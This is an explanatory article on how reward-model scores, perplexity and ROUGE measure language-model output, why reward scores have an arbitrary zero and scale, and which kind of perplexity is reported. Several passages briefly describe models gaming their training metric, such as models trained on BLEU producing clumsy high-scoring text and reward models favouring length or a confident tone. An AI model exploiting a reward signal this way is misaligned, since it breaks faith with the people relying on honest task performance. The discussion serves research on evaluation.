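# Reward model scores as measures of language model output quality, and how they relate to perplexity

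## What are reward scores, perplexity and reference overlap?

A reward score is a number that one trained model gives to another model's answer, and a higher score should mean a better answer. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a given text, and lower is better. Reference overlap is the share of words or short word sequences that an answer has in common with an answer somebody wrote beforehand. Researchers report all three as evidence that one language model writes better than another, but they measure different things, and training that raises the reward score can leave the other two unchanged or make them worse.

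### Predicting text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Perplexity turns that last probability into a score. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it as the N-th root of one over the probability of the text, where N is the number of tokens. Without the root, long texts would tend to score worse than short ones.

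$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\right)$$

The right-hand form is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It gives the same answer, and software uses it because a product of thousands of small probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The kettle is boiling" the probabilities 0.25, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.5, each conditional on the tokens before it. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of the reciprocal, 256, which is 4. The same result comes from averaging the natural logs of the probabilities, which are −1.386, −2.773, −0.693 and −0.693. Their average is −1.386, and the exponential of 1.386 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model does as well on this text as if it had spread its probability evenly over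 four tokens, including the correct one, at every step.

Perplexity on real text can differ greatly between models. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. The model that used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 109.

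Perplexity depends on both the text and the model predicting it, so a reported figure means little without knowing whose text was used and which model predicted it. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, because perplexity is averaged over tokens and different vocabularies split the same text into different tokens. Jurafsky and Martin add that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on a practical task but doesn't guarantee it.

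The term "perplexity" comes from IBM's speech-recognition group, which used it in the 1970s. A speech recogniser has to choose between transcriptions that sound alike, such as "back soonish" and "bassoon dish", and the more probable word sequence is usually the right one. Predicting text well was therefore very close to what the engineers wanted.

Developers first pretrain a large language model by adjusting its parameters to raise the average log-probability of the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, so pretraining lowers perplexity on the training text. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out that this objective weights every token equally, whatever the quality of the surrounding text. It doesn't distinguish answers that people would like from answers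 they wouldn't. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, another chapter of their textbook, reproduce an early example of the resulting failure. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a pretrained GPT model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity, which is a plausible continuation of the text but useless as an answer.

### Comparing with a reference answer

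The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on example answers. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good response, and continue training on this much smaller dataset with the same next-token objective.

Example answers also suggest an obvious test: count how much of the example turns up in what the model wrote. Translation researchers had been doing this since 2002 with a measure named BLEU, which checks how many of a translation's word sequences occur in a human translation. For summaries, Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of measures whose name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. The simplest is ROUGE-1, which counts single words:

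$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\text{words of the reference that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. (Many papers now report a version that also takes in the share of the candidate's words that match. In the following example both versions give the same figures, because all the sentences have nine words.)

Suppose the reference is "The council closed the bridge because of flood damage." The candidate "Officials shut the crossing after rising water weakened it" is a good paraphrase, but its ROUGE-1 is 1/9, or 0.11, because the only word it shares with the reference is "the". The candidate "The council opened the bridge because of flood damage" is false, but it scores 0.89 because it shares eight of the nine words.

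The measure does better than this when averaged over thousands of summaries, since a summary with the right content tends to have many of the right words. But because it compares wording, a model that moves away from the wording of the references gets a lower score whether or not its answers improve.

### Learning from comparisons

For many requests, no single reference makes sense or nobody has time to write one. Picking the better of two answers is much easier, and people can do it without being able to write either. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the chosen one. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the question is whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen answer is that it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected one is a vaguer endorsement of garlic as a natural antibiotic. Many labels come from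 human annotators, and others come from votes on sites such as Reddit or from another language model.

Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer a number called a reward score. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's book on learning from human feedback, describes the standard method. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single score. They then train it on preference pairs to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

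Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The language model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the model will typically lose what it learned in pretraining, because the preference data are small and the reward model is only a noisy stand-in for what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the language model as it was just before preference training:

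$$\text{maximise} \quad \text{average reward score} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{aligned model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The aligned model is the language model during and after this training, and β is a number developers choose to set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if nothing had changed, and 0.64 if the model answered "yes" 99% of the time. With β at 0.1, the move to 90% subtracts 0.037 points of reward, so training favors it if it raises the average reward score by more than that. If the aligned model gives any probability to an answer that was impossible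 under the starting model, the divergence is infinite. Wang and colleagues see this as the main protection against high-scoring gibberish.

In practice, developers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the aligned model and averaging the gap between their log-probabilities under the two models. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, and that the penalty is becoming less common. In 2026 the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi, two Chinese model families, left it out when training models to act as agents. Much of the reward in such training comes from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which are harder to exploit than a reward model. For tasks with no such check, like writing a letter or giving advice, developers still rely on the reward model's score.

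Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on preference pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. It needs two models in memory, while the usual reinforcement-learning method needs four. If a team reports a reward score for a model trained this way, the score normally comes from a reward model that was not used in the training.

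A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. If four answers score 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8, their average is 0.45, and best-of-4 returns the answer that scored 1.1.

### One prompt, two answers

The following example is invented, including its reward scores and perplexities, but the ROUGE-1 figures are real and easy to check. The prompt is "My bread goes stale in a day. What can I do?" and the reference answer is "Keep the bread in a paper bag at room temperature." The perplexities are those of the answers under a third language model, which wrote neither answer.

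| Answer | Reward score (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | ROUGE-1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the bread in a bag at room temperature." | 0.4 | 6 | 0.9 |
| "Slice it today, freeze the slices, and toast each one straight from the freezer." | 1.9 | 14 | 0.1 |

The freezer answer has a much better reward score than the first answer, but worse perplexity and much worse overlap. Many people would also prefer the freezer answer, since freezing does keep bread for longer and the first answer may well describe what the person already does. But the table doesn't show whether the freezer answer is better. The same three numbers could have come from a reward model that gives extra points for length or for a brisk, confident tone, in which case the freezer answer would have scored 1.9 even if it had been bad advice. Perplexity can't distinguish these cases, because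 it measures how predictable the wording is, and good and bad advice can be equally predictable.

### Two research communities

A reward model and a measure like ROUGE both take an answer and output a number for how good it is. In the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names, in two research communities that rarely read each other's work. He acknowledges that developers use reward models to change a language model and evaluation metrics to find out where it falls short, and that metrics tend to be narrower.

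Reward models and evaluation metrics have a common history. Around 2016, researchers used BLEU and similar overlap measures as the reward in reinforcement learning, and models learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Metrics that compare meaning instead of words reduced the problem. Meanwhile, other researchers developed learning from human comparisons, starting with games and robotics in 2017 and leading to an influential paper on text summarisation in 2020. According to Gehrmann, they used little of what metrics researchers had learned. The 2020 paper included a comparison of ROUGE with its human preferences, but did not include the newer meaning-based metrics or existing collections of human preferences. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, contained no evaluation of its reward model. Gehrmann makes a similar complaint about direct preference optimisation,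 whose inventors expressed reward through language-model probabilities without connecting this to the long use of probabilities and perplexity in evaluation.

To measure the separation, he collected up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations a year for each field, and sorted the cited papers by keyword. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. The equivalent share for evaluation metrics was 15–20%, which he attributes to the field's variety, since a paper on summarisation metrics also cites summarisation papers. Reward-model papers also cite newer work. In papers published in 2025, the cited work was on average 3.6 years old for reward models and 5.0 years old for metrics.

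The exact percentages should be read with some caution, as Gehrmann says himself. A cited paper counted as reward-model work if its title or abstract contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", which includes a good deal of general reinforcement learning and inflates the 40%. For metrics, the only keyword was "metric". Lin's abstract for *ROUGE* uses "measures" instead, so a reward-model paper that cites *ROUGE* probably isn't counted as citing metrics work. The gap between the fields is likely real but somewhat narrower than the counts imply.

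His results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In one experiment, he ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark where the task is to pick the better of two translations. On the hard English-to-Chinese pairs it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model. From German and Chinese into English it was right only 59% of the time, against 71% and 77% for GPT-4o. In the other experiment, he asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Their verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.50 or less, while a metric trained for that purpose reached 0.59. A specialised metric can therefore beat a general model in its specialty but lose to one on a very similar task.

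Gehrmann thinks the fields should share methods but not merge. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that researchers should keep the score they train on separate from the score they test with.

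## What does a reward model's number mean?

In the bread example, the freezer answer scored 1.9 and the bag answer 0.4. Only the gap between the scores is meaningful, and a gap of 1.5 predicts that about 82% of raters would choose the freezer answer.

### From choices to scores

The prediction rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things that people had compared two at a time. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks item A over item B is A's share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Lambert gets from strengths to reward scores by writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score and can be positive or negative:

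$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the gap.

During training, the loss on each preference pair depends on how much probability the reward model gave to the choice the rater made:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen over rejected}) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

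| Score gap | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored answer | Loss if the rater chose it | Loss if the rater chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A large score gap in the wrong direction adds a lot to the reward model's loss, so the model can't lower its loss by exaggerating every gap. If many raters compare the same two answers and 60% choose A, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts that 60% will choose A. Training therefore moves the predicted shares towards the observed ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains this for the same procedure applied to image generators.

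In practice, hardly any pair gets more than one vote. Chess ratings use similar mathematics, but they cover a modest number of players who play many games. Preference data has roughly as many answers as comparisons, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The reward model has to estimate how a hundred raters would split on a pair from single votes on other, similar pairs, so the 82% for the freezer answer is an extrapolation and may be quite inaccurate.

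A single scale also implies predictions that may not match raters' choices. If 60% choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, the two score gaps add up to a prediction that 69% will choose A over C. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and sometimes think two answers are equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model.

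### The arbitrary zero

Adding 10 to the scores of both bread answers leaves the gap at 1.5, so the prediction and the loss don't change. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each preference pair compares two answers to one prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the method of that name, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions predict the same choices and, when used for training with the KL penalty, lead to the same aligned model.

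So a score of 3 needn't be good and a score of −2 needn't be bad. This causes trouble as soon as somebody averages scores over prompts. Suppose a reward model gives these (invented) scores to the answers of two language models, P and Q:

| Prompt | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Suggest a name for my cat." | 4 | 3 |
| "Explain this letter from the tax office." | −1 | −2 |

Model P leads Q by 1 on both prompts, so raters should choose P's answer about 73% of the time. Now suppose P's developers test it on 20 cat prompts and 80 tax prompts that score like these, and report an average of 0. Q's developers use 80 cat prompts and 20 tax prompts, and report an average of 2. Q appears to be well ahead, even though it is the worse model, because its developers used more cat prompts, which score higher than tax prompts for both models.

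A reward model that scored every answer to a cat prompt 5 points lower would have the same loss on any set of preference pairs. Under that reward model, P would average −1 and Q −2 on any mix of prompts, so P would be ahead. The preference pairs can't determine which of the two reward models has the right zero point for cat prompts.

The problem goes away if both models answer the same prompts. Write $c(x)$ for the arbitrary constant on prompt $x$, and $p_x$ and $q_x$ for the two models' answers to it:

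$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left[r(x, p_x) + c(x)\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left[r(x, q_x) + c(x)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left[r(x, p_x) - r(x, q_x)\right]$$

Subtracting one model's average score from another's on the same prompts cancels each prompt's constant. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a more general result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*: two reward functions rank all language models the same way by average score exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt. The constants don't cancel in comparisons between prompts, so Model P's scores of 4 and −1 are no evidence that it is better at naming cats than at explaining tax letters. For the same reason, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns against using average reward to decide which prompts are difficult.

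The same problem arises when developers score an answer with an ensemble of reward models and take the median or the minimum, hoping to limit the effect of one model's error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that these statistics are meaningless if each reward model has its own constant. If one of five models puts all its scores for a prompt 10 points below the rest, the minimum for every answer to that prompt will be that model's score. They fix this by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. For a given difference between the two scores, the loss is then lowest when they sum to zero. This gives the ensemble a common zero, but only by convention, since two excellent answers and two terrible ones would both end up centred on 0.

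### Is the zero arbitrary in practice?

The loss doesn't determine the constant for each prompt, but a trained reward model still has one, and these constants could carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this in *Poolwise* (2026) with 378 prompts and four answers to each, which human annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored every answer with six reward models, pooled the answers to all the prompts, and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. The kept answers had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

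They then estimated each prompt's typical score from separately generated answers and subtracted it. This can't change the order of the answers to any one prompt. If the typical scores were pure noise, subtracting them should have helped or at least done no harm. Instead, the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, and it fell most for a reward model trained only on preference pairs. A likely reason is that one network scores the answers to every prompt. If it has learned to give higher scores to answers that follow instructions, a prompt's typical score will tend to be higher when all the answers to it follow instructions.

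The per-prompt constants are still a poor guide to quality. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34–64% of the variation in reward model scores. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the original dataset kept 46–60% of those in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's answers come from different sources and may be better, which would explain some of the increase. Raw scores can therefore help filter a large pool of answers, but a fixed cutoff such as 2 doesn't carry over to new prompts.

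Developers who want a meaningful zero have to collect data that fix it. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the theory does not require the two answers in a comparison to share a prompt, and comparisons across prompts would link the prompts' constants. Developers can also ask raters for absolute judgements, such as whether an answer meets a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) contains a proof that two such standards are enough to fix both the zero and the unit in a reward model that also estimates how noisy raters' choices are.

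### Different reward models, different scales

In theory, the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of reward. Each extra point multiplies the odds that raters choose one answer over another by $e$, about 2.7. If two reward models both predicted perfectly how often raters make each choice, the score differences between answers would be the same in both models.

In real reward models, the gap between two scores can differ from the log-odds that a rater prefers the higher-scored answer, for several reasons. When every rater in the data chose the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the gap depends on when the developers stopped training and how strongly they regularized the model. Careless labels shrink the gaps. Some developers train on ratings instead of pairs, so the scores are in points on the rating scale. One reward model might score two answers 2 and 1 while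 another scores them 20 and 10. Read as log-odds, the second pair of scores implies that about one rater in 22,000 would prefer the lower-scored answer. More probably, the second model uses a different scale.

The usual remedy is to rescale the scores in one of two ways. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest score in a set and divides by the range, so all scores lie between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao et al., 2026) applied it to ten reward models before looking for the answers on which the models disagreed most. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *DARC* (2026) does this separately for each prompt and each reward model before combining their scores.

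Both methods put scores from different reward models on a common range without changing their order within the set. But min-max over a whole dataset leaves the prompt constants in place. Applied to the cat and tax scores, it turns P's average into 0.33 and Q's into 0.67, so Q, the worse model, is still ahead. The result also depends on which scores are in the set. If three language models average 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, their normalised scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, which makes small differences look large. *EmoReward* (2026), which uses min-max to compare seven trained models, warns about this and adds that the results can't be transferred to another benchmark.

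Standardising scores within each prompt removes the constants, and model P then scores higher on the cat and tax prompts. But it also discards the size of the gap between answers. With two answers to a prompt, the standardised scores are always 0.71 and −0.71, whether the raw gap was 0.01 or 10. After either kind of rescaling, the table for converting gaps to percentages no longer applies.

Putting different reward models' scores on the same scale does not make them mean the same thing. *RewardVerse* (2026) tests six reward models for video, with all their scores mapped to a scale from 1 to 5. Some models scored most videos near the bottom, others scored many near the top, and none matched the distribution of human ratings.

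The average reward logged during training is not a reliable way to compare language models trained with different reward models. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained the same language model by reinforcement learning four times, changing only the reward model, which always had about 7 billion parameters. The average reward during training was highest with Beaver-7B and lowest with Starling-7B. Human annotators then compared the trained models' answers with the chosen answers in a public preference dataset. The model trained with Starling-7B had the best result of the four, winning 80% of these comparisons and losing 2%. The model trained with Beaver-7B had the worst, winning 51% and losing 25%.

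Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to inaccurate reward models. Beaver-7B picked the better answer in only 46% of test pairs, which probably explains why its aligned model was poor. But the training scores could have come out in the wrong order even if all four reward models were accurate, because each has its own zero and scale.

The scores became more useful when Liu and colleagues used a fifth reward model, Starling-34B, to score all four aligned models on the same prompts. On the mixed test set, the model trained with Starling-7B averaged −7.5 and the one trained with Beaver-7B averaged −8.5. Human annotators agreed with this ordering, although a Starling reward model may well favour a model trained with a smaller Starling model. All the averages were negative, but that doesn't mean the answers were bad, because the zero point is arbitrary.

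### How often, not how much

Even within a single prompt, where score gaps are meaningful, the gap between two answers' scores measures how often raters prefer one to the other, not how much better they think it is. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, whether they chose it for a slightly warmer greeting or because following the other answer would have lost them a deposit.

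Whitfill and Slocum describe two corrections that nearly every rater would favour. One fixes an obvious spelling error and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Because raters favour both corrections close to 100% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model treats them as equally important. Their main theorem is that no training method that uses only choices between answers can always find the language model people would most want. The proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. One person cares mostly about the first prompt and another mostly about the second, so they want different models. But they make the same choices between answers, so the data they supply are identical.

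Even when two models answer the same prompts, one can raise its average reward score more by tidying the wording of many answers than by correcting one dangerous answer.

Their alternative is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements and trained a model so that the gap between two answers' scores would match the amount. Giving an amount took raters about 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. In a small test with three prompts, where raters could also say which of two whole models they preferred, training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for direct preference optimisation on choices alone. On ordinary held-out pairs, the two methods gave the preferred answer about equally often (52% and 51%), but the method trained on amounts did about 4 percentage points better when the pairs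 were weighted by what raters would pay. The amounts were hypothetical and may differ from what people would actually pay, but the result suggests that raters can supply information that a choice leaves out.

### Many raters, one number

A 60/40 split among raters can mean that everybody is nearly indifferent or that two groups disagree strongly. The reward model's training data include neither the raters' identities nor their reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that in this situation, with enough data and pairs drawn at random, the scores rank answers by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the other answers.

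Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10 units. Including it benefits users by 1.92 units on average. But 80% choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and training on these scores teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

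Pooling isn't always this harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the differences between raters are random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the scores rank answers by average benefit. They also note that giving more weight to strong feelings is risky too, because it can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome. They show that no method can always recover average benefit from pooled choices, however many choices it has.

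A reward model's score also depends on the instructions its raters followed. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both. When they trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer and used the bottom of the range, that last figure fell to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

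*BA-DPO* (2026) proves that if every rater favours a certain type of answer by the same amount, a reward model that treats that type as better can fit the votes as well as one that corrects for the bias. Analysing the votes therefore can't reveal a bias that all raters share equally, only differences between raters' biases.

### Reward without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains no separate reward model, but it does define an implicit reward for each answer. This reward is the change in the answer's log-probability between the starting model and the aligned model, multiplied by the penalty strength β. It is positive if the answer became more probable during training, negative if it became less probable, and 0 if its probability didn't change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to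 one of this form.

The implicit reward measures improvement over what the starting model would have written, not quality itself. A score of 0 means that training didn't change an answer's probability. If the starting model already gave excellent answers to a prompt, training probably won't change their probabilities much, so they will score close to 0. If it usually gave bad answers to another prompt, a mediocre answer may become much more probable and score well above 0.

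Researchers compute an implicit reward by adding up the differences in log-probability between an aligned model and its starting model over all the tokens of the answer. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, an implicit reward from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the best ordinary reward model, though the two also had different training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trains both types with the same data, loss and language model, and the implicit type still does worse. Implicit rewards from two aligned models are also hard to compare if the models had different starting points, because each score is relative to its own starting model.

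## Which perplexity is being reported, and how does preference training move it?

Perplexity has a fixed minimum of 1, whereas the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. But researchers use the word "perplexity" for three different measurements and don't always specify which one they made.

| Measurement | Who wrote the text | Which model scores it | What a low value shows |
|---|---|---|---|
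| Reference-text perplexity | Usually people | The model being evaluated | The model predicts this kind of text well |
| Output perplexity | The model being evaluated | A separate, fixed model | The fixed model finds the answers predictable |
| Self-perplexity | The model being evaluated | The same model | The model puts most of its probability on the words it writes |

Suppose people begin their answers to the bread question with one of five words, each equally often. The starting model gives each word a probability of 0.2, and training changes this to 0.96 for one word and 0.01 for each of the others. The model's perplexity on the openings people wrote rises from 5 to about 40, because four-fifths of those openings use a word that now has a probability of only 0.01. Its perplexity on its own openings falls from 5 to 1.25, because it almost always picks the word with probability 0.96. If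 a third model that gives each of the five words a probability of 0.2 scores the model's openings, their perplexity is 5 both before and after training.

### Reference-text perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin's test on the *Wall Street Journal* measured reference-text perplexity. Researchers also use reference-text perplexity to check whether further training has damaged a model. For example, *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a Llama 2 chat model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after the model was trained to classify film reviews.

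A low perplexity can mislead because the model may have seen the test text in pretraining. Perplexity on a test text also doesn't measure the quality of the model's own answers. The pretrained GPT model that replied to a request about the moon landing with another request could have had a very low perplexity on Wikipedia.

### Output perplexity

The perplexities in the bread table were output perplexities, because a third model scored both answers. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, report this measurement next to reward scores. Their method, AdaSearch, writes an answer in blocks and applies best-of-N sampling to each block instead of to the whole answer. The "uniform" version samples equally often for every block, and the "decay" version samples more often for the early ones. These are their results for DeepSeek-7B on a set of harmful questions:

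| Method | Reward score | Output perplexity | Share of word pairs that are distinct | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.18 | 37.83 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Best-of-N | 0.21 | 34.80 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| AdaSearch, uniform | 0.20 | 10.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| AdaSearch, decay | 0.23 | 10.65 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Quamar and colleagues treat lower perplexity as greater fluency and conclude that AdaSearch improves alignment without losing fluency. But although the uniform version's perplexity was less than a third of best-of-N's, its reward score was slightly lower, and its answers were more repetitive and less coherent by the paper's own measures. More stereotyped answers, such as similar polite refusals, could produce the same drop in perplexity.

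It can also be unclear which model computes the perplexity. The paper's text refers to a separate language model, but its formula uses the symbol that elsewhere denotes the model being evaluated. *STARS* (2025), by many of the same researchers, identifies the scoring model as Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, but its tables don't include any perplexities.

Repetition sharply lowers output perplexity. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 20 under the scorer, and the evaluated model writes it four times in a row. If the scorer gives each token in the three copies a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole passage is 2.2. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a real example from a few sample passages scored by OLMo2-13B. The two passages with the lowest perplexities were one made up of repetitions and one in very simple language.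 The passage with the highest perplexity was well formed and used the word "carrot" to describe a sound.

An answer can also be more predictable than human writing. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), language models rewrote AI-generated text in a human style, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was used to measure perplexity. Text by people had a perplexity of 23.69. Two versions of BART, an older model, came close at 26.69 and 27.15, while Mistral-7B's rewrites scored 9.03. This lower perplexity need not mean that Mistral-7B writes better than people. The paper interprets it as a sign of overly smooth text, though it allows that stereotyped grammar may explain part of the gap.

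Output perplexity requires only the text, so outsiders can measure it for commercial models whose probabilities they can't see. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) uses GPT-2 to score personal narratives before and after AI systems rewrote them. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, which fell to 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4, 20.7 by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewrites were more predictable, which could mean clearer writing or a blander voice.

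Training doesn't move output perplexity in a consistent direction. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used direct preference optimisation to make a multilingual model, mGPT, less toxic. The median perplexity of its continuations rose somewhat, although the distributions before and after largely overlapped. The paper recommends the median over the mean because many continuations had unusually high perplexities, which would skew the mean. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* also associates instruction-tuned models with higher output perplexity, because their continuations tend to be shorter and use a wider vocabulary.

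### Self-perplexity

*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports a measure called self-perplexity. In its tests, text that a model wrote mostly by itself often had the lowest perplexity under that model. Text written by people generally had the highest, and human text that the model had edited was in between. The researchers advise comparing each model's values only with that model's baseline.

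Self-perplexity is easy to lower without improving anything. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would have a self-perplexity close to 1. Many researchers use nucleus sampling, which at a setting of 0.9 picks only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This also lowers self-perplexity, because it keeps unlikely tokens out of the answers.

### Formatting, tokenisers and padding

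Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn. After this training, plain text without the markers can be very unlike the model's expected input. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports an example on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gets about 25%. A chat version of Gemma scored 29% when its answer was the option with the highest log-probability and the prompt had no chat template. After more pretraining on plain text, it scored 53%. Perplexity is also computed from log-probabilities, so a chat model's perplexity on reference text may partly reflect a missing template.

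Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) found that a token stood for 32.35 bits of raw text on average with Gemma 3's tokeniser and 34.94 bits with DeepSeek-V3.1's. If two models with these tokenisers predict a document equally well, giving it the same total probability, a perplexity of 7.5 with Gemma's tokeniser corresponds to 8.8 with DeepSeek's, because the same uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of words or characters instead of tokens removes this difference.

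Padding can cause two errors in perplexity. Software that scores several texts at once fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens, and the perplexity is wrong if the average includes them. Models also output scores for more vocabulary slots than their tokenisers use. Yuan and colleagues remove the unused slots before converting scores to probabilities, because those slots would otherwise take up some of the probability.

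Scoring text at a temperature meant for generation can also distort perplexity. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, and Hunyuan's developers recommend 0.7 for generating text. When Yuan and colleagues scored existing text with Hunyuan-7B at that temperature, they measured 3.336 bits per token, compared with 2.998 at the neutral setting of 1. The change in temperature alone raised perplexity from 8.0 to 10.1.

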